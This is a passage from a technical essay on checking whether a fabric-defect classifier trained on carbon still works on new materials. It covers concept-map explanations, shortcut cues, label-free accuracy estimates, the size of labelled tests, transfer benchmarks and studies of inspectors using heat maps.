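Locality fell before withdrawability in 80% to 89% of cases, depending on the dataset and network. In those cases, there is a period when the cue's traces have spread but replacing the activations at its original position still removes most of its effect. Wang and Lu call the later stage "lock-in" and count it as reached when W stays at or below 0.2 for three points in a row. Accuracy on the worst group of images was 6.1 to 8.6 percentage points higher with their best correction before lock-in than with their best correction after it.

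After lock-in, deleting the gap concept's activations may leave the prediction unchanged even though the network still uses the gap.

The paper is a preprint, and its main tests use pictures of birds and cars, not industrial images. In Waterbirds the cue is the whole background, which covers far more of the image than a gap does. This difference in size also affects the method, because Wang and Lu include a cell of a layer in the cue's area only if the cue covers at least a quarter of the cell. A straight gap 3 pixels wide covers about 38% of a cell 8 pixels wide, but only 19% of one 16 pixels wide. At the grid sizes given earlier for DenseNet121, the rule would exclude the two coarsest layers, where lock-in would be most likely. A lower threshold would include them, but the method would then replace many activations that mostly describe the surrounding cloth.

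Withdrawability is a ratio, so it also doesn't measure the size of the effect. It could be 0.8 at the same layer on both materials while the effect fell from 6.0 on carbon to 1.5 on glass. For a change of material, the total difference between the two runs may be more useful. If removing a gap changes the first layers equally on both materials but changes the third block far less on glass, the network probably loses information about the gap around that block.

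Wang and Lu used their measurements to design a repair called Evidence Reset, which adds two small networks and leaves the main classifier unchanged. One network chooses a layer before lock-in, and the other replaces the activations at the cue's position with an estimate of what they would have been without the cue. Accuracy on the worst group reached 93.8% on Waterbirds and 77.3% on UrbanCars, higher than after retraining only the last layer. The repair needs a mask of the unwanted cue for every image, and its training uses only pairs in which removing the cue leaves the correct label unchanged. It could therefore suit a chalk mark, but it would not suit a gap, because removing the gap turns a defective patch into a sound one.

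### A correct location can hide a fragile cue

Sometimes a heat map is enough to expose a problem. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) examined detectors trained only on defect-free items. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's gestures.) On photographs of wood, one simple detector rated a defective piece as more anomalous than a defect-free one about 95% of the time. But the similarity between its heat maps and the defects people had marked was only about 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match. The maps highlighted the stripes of the grain much more than the small holes that were the real defects.

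The inspection case in the 2024 study by Kauffmann and colleagues is more troubling because the maps looked largely right. Their detector, D2Neighbors, compares a new photograph pixel by pixel with stored photographs of defect-free items. The anomaly score is roughly the squared distance to the most similar stored photographs. This simple method reached an F1 score above 0.9 on five of the 15 product types in MVTec AD: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

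The group explained a score by passing it backwards through the calculation and dividing it among the pixels. Most of it went to pixels that contained the defect, but a noticeable part went to irrelevant background. The group then added a step that converts the image into frequencies and back again without changing it, to divide the score among frequencies as well. Low frequencies describe broad shapes, and high frequencies describe variation from one pixel to the next. The unexplained background contributions came mostly from the high frequencies.

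The group now predicted that removing the fine detail would lower the scores. The change of resizing routine described earlier removed that detail, and F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80 as the miss rate rose from 4% to 26%.

The squared distance between two images is the sum of their squared differences at each frequency, so each frequency contributes separately to a score based on that distance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine detail adds 5 to every photograph's score, a faint scratch adds 3, and the detector flags scores above 7. A sound item scores 5 and a scratched one 8. After the change of routine, fine detail adds only 1, so the scratched item scores 4 and passes. The scratch looks the same and still adds 3, but the threshold depended on fine detail that is now mostly gone.

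Other versions of the detector support this account. Squaring gives large differences more weight than small ones. When the group used absolute differences instead, so that many small background differences counted for more, F1 fell from 0.93 with the old routine to 0.74 with the new one. With fourth powers, which favour large differences even more, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.83. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a pretrained network, went from 0.92 to 0.85. To fix the problem, the group blurred every image before it reached the detector. D2Neighbors then scored 0.94 with the old routine and 0.93 with the new one, and PatchCore scored 0.97 and 0.96. Blurring slightly improved the results even with the old routine, so the fine detail had probably contributed little useful information.

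These figures come from the preprint and are averages over five product types, and the change of routine was simulated rather than observed in a real deployment. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that the study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, so exact values are best taken from the journal. Kauffmann and colleagues note that supervised networks develop some frequency filtering of their own, so a classifier trained on labelled defects may be less vulnerable. PatchCore's drop in performance suggests that a pretrained network does not offer full protection.

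A heat map gives each pixel one value, so it can't separate a broad dark line from the fine texture at its edge where the two share pixels. ECLAD's masks and the basic removal test have the same limitation. Replacing a gap with sound weave removes its darkness, sharp edges and loose fibres together, so an effect of 6.0 doesn't show which of these the network was using. The engineer can follow up with narrower edits, such as blurring the gap while keeping it dark, or lightening it while keeping its edges sharp. If blurring alone accounts for 4 of the 6 points, a new camera or software update that blurs the image could remove most of the cue even while the plant still uses only carbon.

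### Whether concept explanations match the network

This editing would be less necessary if we knew that the concepts and their importance scores described the network's calculation. Kumar and Ahuja tested this for seven methods that extract concepts without labels, asking whether a person could work out the network's output from the explanation alone. Their test, called SURF, multiplies the strength of each concept in an image by its importance for a class, adds up the products and compares the sums with the real logits.

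They use two measures of error. One is the average absolute difference between real and reconstructed logits over all classes. The other is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two sets match after softmax, from 0 for a perfect match to 1. Suppose the real logits for gap, fold and normal are 4, 1 and 1, and an explanation gives 4, 3 and 0. Both rank gap highest, but the average logit error is 1.0 and the second error is 0.22, mainly because the explanation gives fold a probability of 0.27 instead of 0.05.

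Before testing the methods, Kumar and Ahuja checked the measures on three explanations whose quality they knew. The first was the network's own last layer, which is a perfect explanation by construction. The second had the same concepts but random importance scores, and the third was entirely random. One earlier measure gave the first two the same perfect rating because it ignores importance scores. Another rated the entirely random explanation above the perfect one on some metrics. SURF gave the perfect explanation no error and the other two large errors.

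None of the seven methods passed. On a network that sorts photographs into about a hundred object categories, a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few patterns from a large set, did best. Its second error was 0.195, not far below the 0.22 in the example. CRAFT scored 0.878 and ConceptShap 0.882, barely better than the fully random explanation at 0.883. CRAFT's reconstruction still picked the same top class as the network for 90.6% of images. An explanation can therefore point to the right class and be badly wrong about how close the other classes came. An engineer needs to know how close they came when a new material pushes gaps towards "normal".

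SURF is a strict test, and a method can do badly on it because its numbers are on the wrong scale. Kumar and Ahuja looked only at the final layer and allowed each method only five concepts per class, although more concepts helped some methods but not others. ECLAD was not among the seven methods they tested, and SURF in its present form can't test it because ECLAD's descriptors come from several layers. But there is no more reason to trust ECLAD's importance scores without checking them than those of the other methods. The gap concept's score of 0.14 on carbon is still an estimate, which somebody should check by removing gaps.

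Researchers can also test importance scores on networks whose use of a shortcut they control. *Hide and Seek* (2026), which proposes a method for attributing predictions to concepts, planted a shortcut in varying shares of the training images, from 0% to 100%. As expected, the scores for real concepts fell as the classifier came to prefer the shortcut. Their fall correlated with the loss of accuracy on images without the shortcut, at 0.85 for portraits and 0.82 for everyday scenes. These correlations show that the scores move in the right direction, but they would be just as high if every score were ten times too large. They were also measured on familiar kinds of image.

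### After retraining on the new material

If the removal test shows that the classifier hardly uses gaps as a cue on glass, the plant will probably retrain it on labelled glass patches and might then draw new concept maps to see what has changed. There is some reason to expect the maps to show very little.

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, studied what happens inside CLIP when people adapt it to a new task. Their tool, PatchSAE, is a sparse autoencoder that describes each small square of an image as a combination of patterns from a set of 49,152. It uses the output of the second-last of CLIP's 12 image layers and can mark where in the image a pattern is active. To test how the patterns affect classification, they replaced the layer's output with PatchSAE's reconstruction and switched off selected patterns.

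They then compared CLIP before and after adaptation. The patterns' activity changed slightly, but concepts already present in the original model could explain most of the improvement. Adaptation mainly changed which concepts counted towards which class.

The adaptation method that Lim and colleagues studied made this outcome more likely. It keeps all of CLIP's weights fixed and trains only a few additional inputs, which limits how far the model can develop new concepts. CLIP was also trained on a wide variety of images, so it probably already has a usable concept for most tasks. A network trained on three classes of carbon patches has far fewer concepts to reuse, and fully retraining it on glass may well create new ones.

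If the plant retrains only the last layer, ECLAD with the same centroids will produce identical gap masks before and after, even if the retrained classifier no longer uses gaps at all. No experiment is needed to show this, because ECLAD takes its descriptors from earlier layers, whose activations do not change.

The effect on the prediction can meanwhile change substantially. Suppose h has only two entries, and that editing does no damage this time. Removing a gap changes h by (2, 1) on carbon and by (0.5, 0.25) on glass. With weights of 2.5 and 1 for the "gap" class, the effects are 6 on carbon and 1.5 on glass. Retraining on glass might raise the weights to 10 and 4, which would increase the effect to 6 on glass and 24 on carbon. A slight irregularity in carbon that changes h by a quarter as much as a gap would then add 6 points to the "gap" score, as much as a real gap did before retraining,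 and the classifier might start to reject sound carbon parts. A plant that still produces both materials should therefore repeat the removal test on both.

If the plant retrains every layer, the old centroids may no longer fit, even on carbon. The engineer would then have to extract the concepts again and match them to cues before comparing masks. The removal test can still run unchanged, because it needs only the edited photographs and the class scores.

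## Whether the cue still indicates a defect

Even if the carbon model passes the removal test on a new cloth, most of its alarms there could be false, as with the regular holes in the open weave.

### How a cue loses its value

The diagnostic value of a cue is P(defect | cue), the share of parts with the cue that are defective. By Bayes' rule, it depends on how common defects are and how often the cue appears on defective and on sound parts:

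P(defect | cue) = P(cue | defect) P(defect) / [P(cue | defect) P(defect) + P(cue | sound) P(sound)]

In an example with invented numbers, a plant makes 1,000 carbon parts, of which 100 are defective. A dark line appears on 95% of the defective parts and 2% of the sound ones, or 95 defective and 18 sound parts. The line's diagnostic value, meaning the share of parts with the line that are defective, is 95/113, or 84%. The plant then switches to a coarser weave, in which shadows between the threads put the same dark line on 30% of sound parts. Now 95 defective and 270 sound parts have the line, and its diagnostic value falls to 95/365, or 26%. A classifier that flags every part with a dark line applies the same rule as before and still misses only 5% of the defective parts.

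Whether 26% is too low depends on what the plant does with flagged parts. If it scraps them all, it now throws away 2.8 sound parts for each defective one, up from 0.2. If it sends them to an inspector, the cue is still useful, because only 0.8% of the parts without a line are defective. The inspector would find 95 of the 100 defective parts by examining 365 parts instead of 1,000.

The value also changes when only the defect rate changes. If 1% of the carbon parts were defective instead of 10%, the value would be 32%, even though the line would appear on the same shares of defective and sound parts as before. The plant should therefore record those two shares and combine them with the current defect rate. This matters especially for test sets, which often contain far more defects than production does. In a test set that is half defective, the coarse-weave cue's value would be 76%.

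### Two plants with identical photographs

Unlabelled photographs can't reveal such a loss of value, however many are taken. Suppose two plants each take 1,000 photographs of a new cloth, the two sets are identical pixel for pixel, and 365 photographs in each set show a dark line. In the first plant, 95 of those 365 parts are defective. In the second, 300 are, because its buyer also rejects narrow gaps. Both plants use the same network, so all concept masks, distances to centroids, class scores and removal test results are the same. Yet 26% of the alarms are correct in the first plant and 82% in the second.

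An expert might tell a gap from a shadow in the photograph, but that judgement is itself a label for the image. If whether the mark is a defect depends on the buyer's standard, or on something the camera can't record, such as the depth of a gap, even the expert needs more than the image.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that complete knowledge of the labelled old data and the distribution of the new images is enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new images only if some assumption about the shift also fixes the probability of each label for each new image. Without such an assumption, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

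Without labels for the new images, a cautious classifier can give inspectors unnecessary work. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that may return several labels, such as "gap or normal", when the correct one is uncertain. They compare two situations with the same old data and the same new images, but different true labels for those images. A classifier that includes the right label often enough in both situations must return larger sets of labels than necessary in one of them. In the example, the first plant's inspectors would have to check patches that only the second plant needs to check.

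### What label-free estimates assume

Many methods nevertheless estimate accuracy from unlabelled images. They must assume something about the shift, and different assumptions can give very different estimates from the same images. In the coarse-weave example, the engineer knows the figures for carbon and sees that the share of parts with a dark line has risen from 11.3% to 36.5%. The table compares the estimates under covariate shift and label shift with the true values.

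| | Defective parts | Correct alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: a line is as likely to mean a defect as on carbon | 31% | 84% | 94% |
| Label shift: lines are as common on defective and on sound parts as on carbon | 37% | 97% | 97% |
| True values for the coarse weave | 10% | 26% | 72.5% |

Real estimators use more than the presence of one cue, so they might detect that the weave is coarser. But that still wouldn't show whether the lines indicate defects. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with continuous data, in which any method that is right under covariate shift is wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

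The usual assumption is covariate shift, as in the problem statement of *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026). *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a common technique, importance weighting, which gives more weight to the labelled old images that resemble the new ones and then calculates accuracy on the weighted set. This could work for a change in how often folds or gaps occur in particular places, but it can't work well for a move from carbon to flax, because the carbon set contains no images of pale fabric to weight more heavily.

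Garg and colleagues' method, Average Thresholded Confidence, estimates the error on new images from the network's confidence, such as its highest softmax value. If a classifier is wrong on 4% of labelled old images, and 4% of those images have a confidence below 0.7, the method sets its threshold at 0.7. If 15% of the new images then fall below 0.7, the estimated error is 15%. The carbon model made no errors on its test set, so its threshold could be anywhere below the lowest confidence in that set. The estimate for glass would then depend heavily on a single carbon patch.

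The method was more accurate than earlier ones in most of the group's tests, several of which used DenseNet121, the same design as the carbon model. For ImageNet, its better version was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on new photographs that other people had collected of the same object classes. The average error was larger, between 6.6 and 18.3 points on four datasets, when the new images showed kinds of object that belonged to the same broad classes but were missing from the training data. A gap in a new fabric seems closer to this second case.

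The method would probably fail badly on the coarse weave. The shadows look like gaps to the network, so it would assign them the same high confidence, and the method would count the false alarms as correct. Garg and colleagues derive another failure from a simplified model with one feature that fully determines the label and one shortcut. The estimate remains correct however often the shortcut fails, but it becomes too optimistic if the valid feature covers a narrower range than before. The lower contrast of gaps in pale fabrics might have this effect.

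*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tested a transport-based estimate on radar rather than images. Most of the estimate's errors were below 0.1, and it was less sensitive than average confidence to shifts in the detector's predicted labels. But an error near 0.1, or ten percentage points, would be too large for a plant that may need to distinguish a miss rate of 1% from one of 5%. The method also uses the class frequencies from training as its reference, so its estimates could be wrong if defects became more common. A sudden drop in such an estimate is a good reason to collect labels, but a plant still needs them when the estimate is steady.

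### Designing the labelled test

For a labelled test, inspectors look at photographs of parts made of the new cloth and record which parts are defective, without seeing the classifier's predictions. If a photograph isn't enough, they examine the part itself. The engineer then calculates the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Accuracy alone would hide the misses, since a classifier that passed every part would be 90% accurate if 10% of parts were defective.

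A test with no misses doesn't prove that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses among n independent defective samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the classifier misses none of the defective samples, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 9.5% for 30 samples, 5% for 59 and 1% for 299. One miss among 59 raises the limit to about 7.8%. A plant that wants to allow for one miss and still claim a miss rate of at most 5% needs 93 defective samples.

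Testing several classes at once takes more labels. Han and colleagues describe a labelled audit that sets a confidence threshold for each class, using a condition of the same form, (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ/(2K). Here m is the number of labelled samples in a class, α the allowed share of errors, δ the allowed risk that the guarantee fails, and K the number of classes. For gap, fold and normal, with α and δ both at 5%, each class needs at least 94 samples. If a class has fewer, the audit can keep its guarantee only by including that class among the possible labels for every patch. Rare classes require checking more patches because inspectors have to find the samples first. If 2% of patches have a gap, finding 59 gaps takes about 2,950 randomly chosen patches.

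Labeling only the patches that the classifier flags leaves the miss rate unknown. For example, a classifier might flag 600 of 10,000 patches, of which inspectors confirm 400 as defective. If they also examine 300 random patches from the 9,400 that passed and find no defects, the share of defects among the passed patches could still be as high as 1%, or 94 patches. The miss rate could then be 94/494, or 19%, far above the 1% that the inspectors might expect.

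The formula also assumes that the samples are independent, but neighbouring patches of cloth are not. If 60 defective patches come from six rolls, and the classifier either catches or misses all the gaps in a roll, the test effectively has six samples and its upper limit is 39%, not 5%. The true limit is probably between the two. The engineer should therefore draw a few defects from each of many rolls, production days and suppliers, and report the results for each batch as well as the total.

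Splitting the results by whether ECLAD marked the gap concept can show where the errors come from. This table uses invented results for 100 defective and 400 sound glass patches.

| Gap concept | Defective patches | Missed | Sound patches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 70 | 4 (6%) | 120 | 84 (70%) |
| Not marked | 30 | 24 (80%) | 280 | 3 (1%) |

Most misses are patches where the concept was not marked, so the plant should find out why the network doesn't detect those defects. Expert-drawn outlines would show whether the defects are visible gaps or something else. The false alarms occur because the concept also appears on 30% of sound patches. If 10% of parts were defective, a marked patch would have only a 21% chance of being defective. If errors were equally common in both rows, the mask would not help an inspector decide which predictions to doubt. Splitting the results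 this way leaves few samples in each group. Even if the classifier had caught all 30 unmarked defects, the upper limit on the miss rate for that group would have been 9.5%.

Unlabelled patches can make the estimate more precise without more labelling. The engineer can make a rough estimate from the classifier's predictions on many unlabelled patches, then correct it using the errors found in the labelled sample. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) develops this approach for true-positive and false-positive rates, including under covariate shift. The approach helps most when the predictions are good, so the gain may be small on a cloth that the classifier handles badly.

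The way inspectors correct doubtful labels can bias the test. To clean their gearbox dataset, Bauer and colleagues repeatedly trained models, reviewed the images the models got wrong, and corrected mistaken labels. The number of wrong predictions fell from 1,161 to 390. This method removes real errors, but it misses wrong labels that match the model's wrong predictions. Their later review of uncertain patches partly avoided this problem because it also included predictions that matched the labels. In a test, inspectors could recheck a random sample of all labels.

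### Scarce defects and synthetic substitutes

Many plants will struggle to find 59 defects of one kind. WFDD, a set of woven-fabric images, has 241 defective images in four classes, or about 60 per class, according to Cheng and colleagues' overview of public datasets. Testing the classifier on all 60 would leave none for training, and if it caught every one, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 5%. MVTec AD has 1,258 defective images of 73 kinds of defect, or about 17 of each. If the classifier missed none of the 17, the upper limit would be 16%.

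Sound samples are easier to get than defective ones, and they can expose a bad cue. In the coarse-weave example, inspectors who examined 300 sound parts would find dark lines on about 90. If 10% of parts are defective, the diagnostic value could be at most 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 27%, even if every defective part had a line. The plant would know that most alarms are false before collecting any defective parts. But sound samples can't show whether the classifier catches defects.

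Synthetic defects can partly make up for this. Suppose an engineer makes hundreds of gaps of different widths and finds that the classifier misses 40% of the narrow ones and 2% of the wide ones. The miss rate in production depends on how common each width is there. If half of the real gaps are narrow, the classifier misses 21% of them overall, but if only 10% are narrow, it misses 5.8%. A fairly small sample of real gaps could be enough to estimate these shares, but the calculation only holds if the classifier misses real and artificial gaps of the same width equally often. Synthetic defects also leave out any type that nobody thought to make, and they don't show whether a gap of a given width weakens the part.

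It is also hard to know how realistic synthetic defects are. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Augmented Transformer with Domain-specific Enhancement*, generate "droplets" that imitate oxidation spots on metal. They start with a polygon, make its outline irregular with smooth random noise, and scatter bright points inside. On SSIM, a measure of image similarity where 1 means identical, the droplets scored 0.436 against real defects, only slightly above the 0.422 for simple motion blur. Leaving the droplets out of training lowered the detector's main score for whole images only from 93.8% to 93.56%. The droplets may be useful for training, but these results give little reason to use them in place of real defects in a test.

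### Measured transfer between products and conditions

Several recent studies measured how well inspection models work after a change of part, material or imaging conditions. Bauer and colleagues' gearbox study split its data in four increasingly difficult ways: by random image, by side of the gear teeth, by part, and by category of part. Performance fell with each harder split.

In *UniSpector*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined seven public datasets into a benchmark called InsA. Their program takes up to five example photographs of each defect class and searches other images for similar defects. They trained it on some defect classes from four datasets, then tested it on the remaining classes of those datasets and on all classes of three others. Liu and colleagues trained their detector on defect-free images from KolektorSDD2, a dataset of metal surfaces, and tested it on an older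 dataset from the same series, on magnetic tiles and on rails.

The IDA 2026 challenge tested programs on microscope images of semiconductor wafers. The organisers provided 1,492 training images and tested on 2,323 others with different lighting, wafer textures and defect sizes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the results in *ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Cross-Scenario Defect Detection and Fine-Grained Severity Grading*. One team of entrants, Li, Wang and Wang (2026), published a comparison with its own validation data in *Cross-Scenario Industrial Defect Detection via Domain-Robust Training and Metric-Aligned Selection*.

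| Study | What changed | Familiar conditions | New conditions | Cues examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer and colleagues | category of gearbox part | F1 above 96% | F1 63–71% | heat maps of a few patches |
| Kim and colleagues | product, material and imaging | AP50 38–69% | AP50 14–33% | no |
| Liu and colleagues | product and imaging | image AUROC 93.8% | about 55% on the older set, 56% on tiles | no |
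| Li and colleagues | lighting, texture and defect size | localisation 0.826, screening 0.543 | localisation 0.489, screening 0.696 | no |

Scores in different rows are not comparable. AP50 summarises the share of predicted boxes that are correct as the program finds more of the defects. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. Image AUROC is the chance that a random defective image gets a higher anomaly score than a random sound one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

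The F1 scores on new gearbox parts are even worse than they look. About 47% of all images in the dataset show defects, and a program that flagged every image in a set with that share would get an F1 of about 64%. The share varies by part category, so the comparison is rough, but some of the trained models may have been of little practical use on unfamiliar parts.

In InsA, part of the decline may have causes other than the new products. Tests on familiar datasets covered one to 28 defect classes, while those on new datasets covered 44 to 71, and more classes probably make the task harder. AP50 also fell on familiar products when the defect classes were new. On the Real-IAD dataset, it was 90% when training included all classes but 69.1% on classes left out of training. Fine-tuning on other plants' images didn't reliably help. For YOLOE, a competing program, it lowered AP50 on two of the three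 new datasets (from 4.9% to 3.3% and from 7.2% to 3.5%) and raised it on the third (from 14.4% to 17.7%). The benchmark has no images of sound parts, so it can't measure how many of those a program would flag.

Liu and colleagues conclude that their detector generalises well, mainly because its pixel-level AUROC remained near 90% on the new datasets. That score can be high even if the detector is useless for sorting parts. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels. If 1% of them wrongly look defective, the pixel score hardly changes, but a sound image then contains 655 suspicious pixels. A localisation measure that is more sensitive to false marks fell from 0.49 to 0.0021 on the older set. The group partly blames a fixed threshold for the low image-level scores. But AUROC compares scores across all thresholds, so this could be the cause only if the image scores came from maps that had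 already been cut off at the threshold. The competing methods also scored close to 50% on the older set. (The text and tables of the paper differ by up to two points on the image-level results.)

Defect-free images were also the main difficulty in the wafer challenge. The challenge's screening score combines the share of defective images flagged with the share of defect-free images passed. Scores ranged from 0.255 to 1.000 across 14 teams, and the team with the best localisation score, 0.772, had the worst screening score. Sun and colleagues identify false alarms under changed conditions as the main bottleneck.

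Two teams got a perfect screening score, and both used an anomaly detector alongside a conventional defect detector. This suggests that a good model of sound wafers helps. But one of them trained its anomaly detector on 720 of 901 sound images, although the official training set has only 319. The organisers' report doesn't explain where the extra images came from. If some showed the new conditions, the task would have been easier for that team.

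Li and colleagues' results show that a plant tracking only an overall score can miss larger changes in its components. Their total fell slightly, from 0.596 on held-out training data to 0.564 on the official test, while localisation fell by 0.337 and screening improved by 0.153. The improvement is surprising and may reflect a different mix of images rather than better screening under new conditions.

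None of these studies changed only the material or only the supplier. Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker results on new datasets mainly to lighting, texture and the way the images were taken, but their benchmark changes all of these together with the product. Kauffmann and colleagues isolated one cause in their resizing experiment, but it was image processing. To isolate the effect of the material in fabric, a plant would have to make gaps of the same widths in two different cloths and photograph both with the same camera and lamp. A solar-cell plant could photograph cells from two suppliers with the same camera, and a foundry could pour two alloys into the same mould.

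Only Bauer and colleagues looked at cues. They drew a few heat maps and suggested a possible shortcut. Most individual parts have either mostly acceptable or mostly defective images, so a model may learn to recognise the part and predict its usual label, much as the pneumonia classifier recognised hospitals. A labelled test could check for this by comparing acceptable and defective images of the same part. A model that had learned only to recognise the part would do no better than chance at telling them apart.

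## When these checks justify relying on predictions

A plant relies on the carbon model for glass fabric when it ships parts without further inspection because the model passed them. Suppose an engineer has mapped the gap concept on glass and the masks look right. An argument from those masks to the decision to ship needs five premises, and localisation supports only some of them.

### From a located concept to a decision

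| Premise | What localisation contributes |
|---|---|
| ECLAD marks the gap concept at gaps in the glass photographs | Direct support, once an expert's outlines confirm the marks |
| The marks show that the network represents these gaps as it did on carbon | Partial support, because ECLAD has to assign every pixel to some concept |
| The prediction depends on the gap | None |
| A gap in glass still makes a part defective | None |
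| No other cue and no new type of defect causes many errors | Very little, though fresh clusters may hint at new defects |

If all five premises are true, the plant has good reason to rely on the predictions. But the uncertainty about each premise adds up. Suppose the engineer is certain that the masks are right and that they reflect the network's own representation, and gives each of the other three premises an 80% chance of being true if those above it in the table are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8³, or about 51%.

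This is a lower limit, since the predictions can be good even if a premise is false. For example, the network might rely on the threads that bunch up beside the gap instead of the gap itself, and that could work just as well on glass. A labelled test doesn't depend on any of the premises about concepts.

### What a pass and a failure are worth

Call the model valid on glass if its miss rate and false-alarm rate there are within the plant's limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineer starts with a 60% chance that the model is valid, and that the masks pass the localisation check in 90% of valid cases and 50% of invalid ones. By Bayes' rule:

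P(valid | pass) = 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 73%

P(valid | failure) = 0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 23%

A pass raises the chance that the model is valid by 13 percentage points, and a failure lowers it by 37 points. A pass is weak evidence because an invalid model can easily produce good masks, for example if regular holes in the weave look like gaps. In this example, a failure is strong evidence only because valid models rarely fail. If a brighter cloth shifted the descriptors enough to make 40% of valid models fail, a failure would lower the chance only to 55%.

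Passing the same kind of check again adds little evidence that a model is valid. A model that is invalid because gaps no longer affect its prediction will pass every time. If each model either always passes or always fails, the chance that a model is valid is 73% after ten passes, the same as after one. In that case, an engineer who repeated the check on ten batches of photographs and treated the results as independent would incorrectly calculate a 99.8% chance.

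A labelled test gives far stronger evidence than the localisation check. If valid models pass it 95% of the time and invalid ones 5%, a pass raises the chance that the model is valid from 60% to 97% without any masks. Passing the localisation check first would raise the final figure only to 98%, provided the two tests err independently. The masks are therefore most useful for screening. In the example, 26% of models fail the localisation check, and the plant can then look for the cause before paying for labels. A failure alone doesn't justify abandoning the model, because almost a quarter of the models that fail are valid.

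### Whether a mask can confirm a prediction

Posada-Moreno and colleagues make a stronger claim for localisation. They write that locating concepts in new samples gives experts knowledge about whether predictions are correct, especially when the textile differs from the original data or someone challenges a prediction.

A mask can help an inspector confirm a prediction even if nobody knows whether the network used the marked area. A gap of 420 pixels fills about 0.3% of a carbon patch, so an inspector could easily overlook it. If the model predicts "gap" and the mask marks a thin line, the inspector can look there, recognise a gap and confirm the prediction within seconds. If people disagree about a prediction, the mask also gives them a specific area to examine, which a class label alone doesn't.

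The inspector's examination of the cloth justifies accepting the prediction here. A random mark would serve equally well if it happened to land on the gap. The inspector's confirmation covers only that one part. It is evidence about later parts only if the plant counts how many flagged parts the inspectors confirm, which amounts to a labelled test of the alarms.

Even for flagged parts, the explanation method has to mark the right place. *An Interactive Explanatory AI System for Industrial Quality Control* (Müller, März and colleagues, 2022) tested several common explanation methods on photographs of metal castings and found that their maps did not mark the real defects reliably enough. The team instead trained a network to locate defects, using 86 images with hand-drawn masks. A second program learned rules for judging whether a casting was acceptable from the size, position and shape of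 the located defects. If an inspector accepts a decision but rejects the rule behind it, the program adds a training example that discourages that rule. This works because the rule the inspector sees produced the decision, whereas an ECLAD mask may mark something that had no effect on the prediction.

When the model passes a part, the mask usually marks no defect for an inspector to check. An empty mask could mean that the part is sound or that the network missed a defect. To find out, the inspector would have to search the whole part, which is the work the classifier was meant to save. The empty mask also doesn't independently confirm the pass, because both come from the same activations. If the network fails to respond to bright gaps on a light table, the prediction and the mask will both be wrong.

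The asymmetry isn't complete. In the carbon data, Posada-Moreno and colleagues found the gap concept in patches labelled "normal", so masks can sometimes expose a missed defect. Suppose the model passes 900 parts, 20 of them defective, and ECLAD marks a gap on 8 of the defective parts and 45 of the sound ones. Inspectors who checked these 53 parts would find 8 defective parts that the model had missed. The other 847 would still include 12 defective parts with no marked gap to identify them, and missed defects are the most serious errors for aircraft parts.

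Studies of explanations are more informative when they count inspectors' errors than when they measure increases in trust, because an explanation can increase trust in a wrong prediction. Posada-Moreno and colleagues suggest that future work could measure the value of explanations by how much they increase trust or by the biases they help people find.

### Inspectors working with highlighted images

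The best evidence from a factory comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They asked workers at a Siemens plant in Switzerland to judge 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, within 35 minutes. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100, and a randomly assigned group also saw a heat map of suspected defects. The final sample had 48 workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience.

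Workers with heat maps caught 93.0% of the defects, and those with only the score caught 82.0%. Balanced accuracy was 96.3% with heat maps and 88.6% without them, and the workers with heat maps took no longer. The AI alone caught 92.9% of the defects, so workers without heat maps caught fewer than the AI did. Workers with heat maps matched the AI's detection rate and raised fewer false alarms.

The heat maps also seemed to help workers notice the AI's mistakes. Workers who had them overruled 96.9% of its wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those without them. The reported rates imply that the AI made only five mistakes on the 200 images: two missed defects and three false alarms. Even if workers with heat maps corrected every false alarm, they must have caught the two missed defects at least 92% of the time to average 96.9%. This is encouraging for parts that an AI wrongly passes,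 though two boards are very little evidence.

Senoner and colleagues got a less favourable result when 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8% by reducing false alarms, but the radiologists found 90.4% of the images with lesions with or without them. Radiologists with heat maps overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, slightly fewer than the 57.7% overruled by those without.

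A person can check a highlighted spot more easily on a circuit board than on an X-ray, because a missing component is obvious once somebody points to it, while a faint shadow may remain ambiguous. Gaps in fabric are probably more like missing components. But the circuit-board AI had learned from images of products like those in the test, and its heat maps marked deviations from a faultless product. On an unfamiliar weave, such heat maps might mark sound cloth everywhere.

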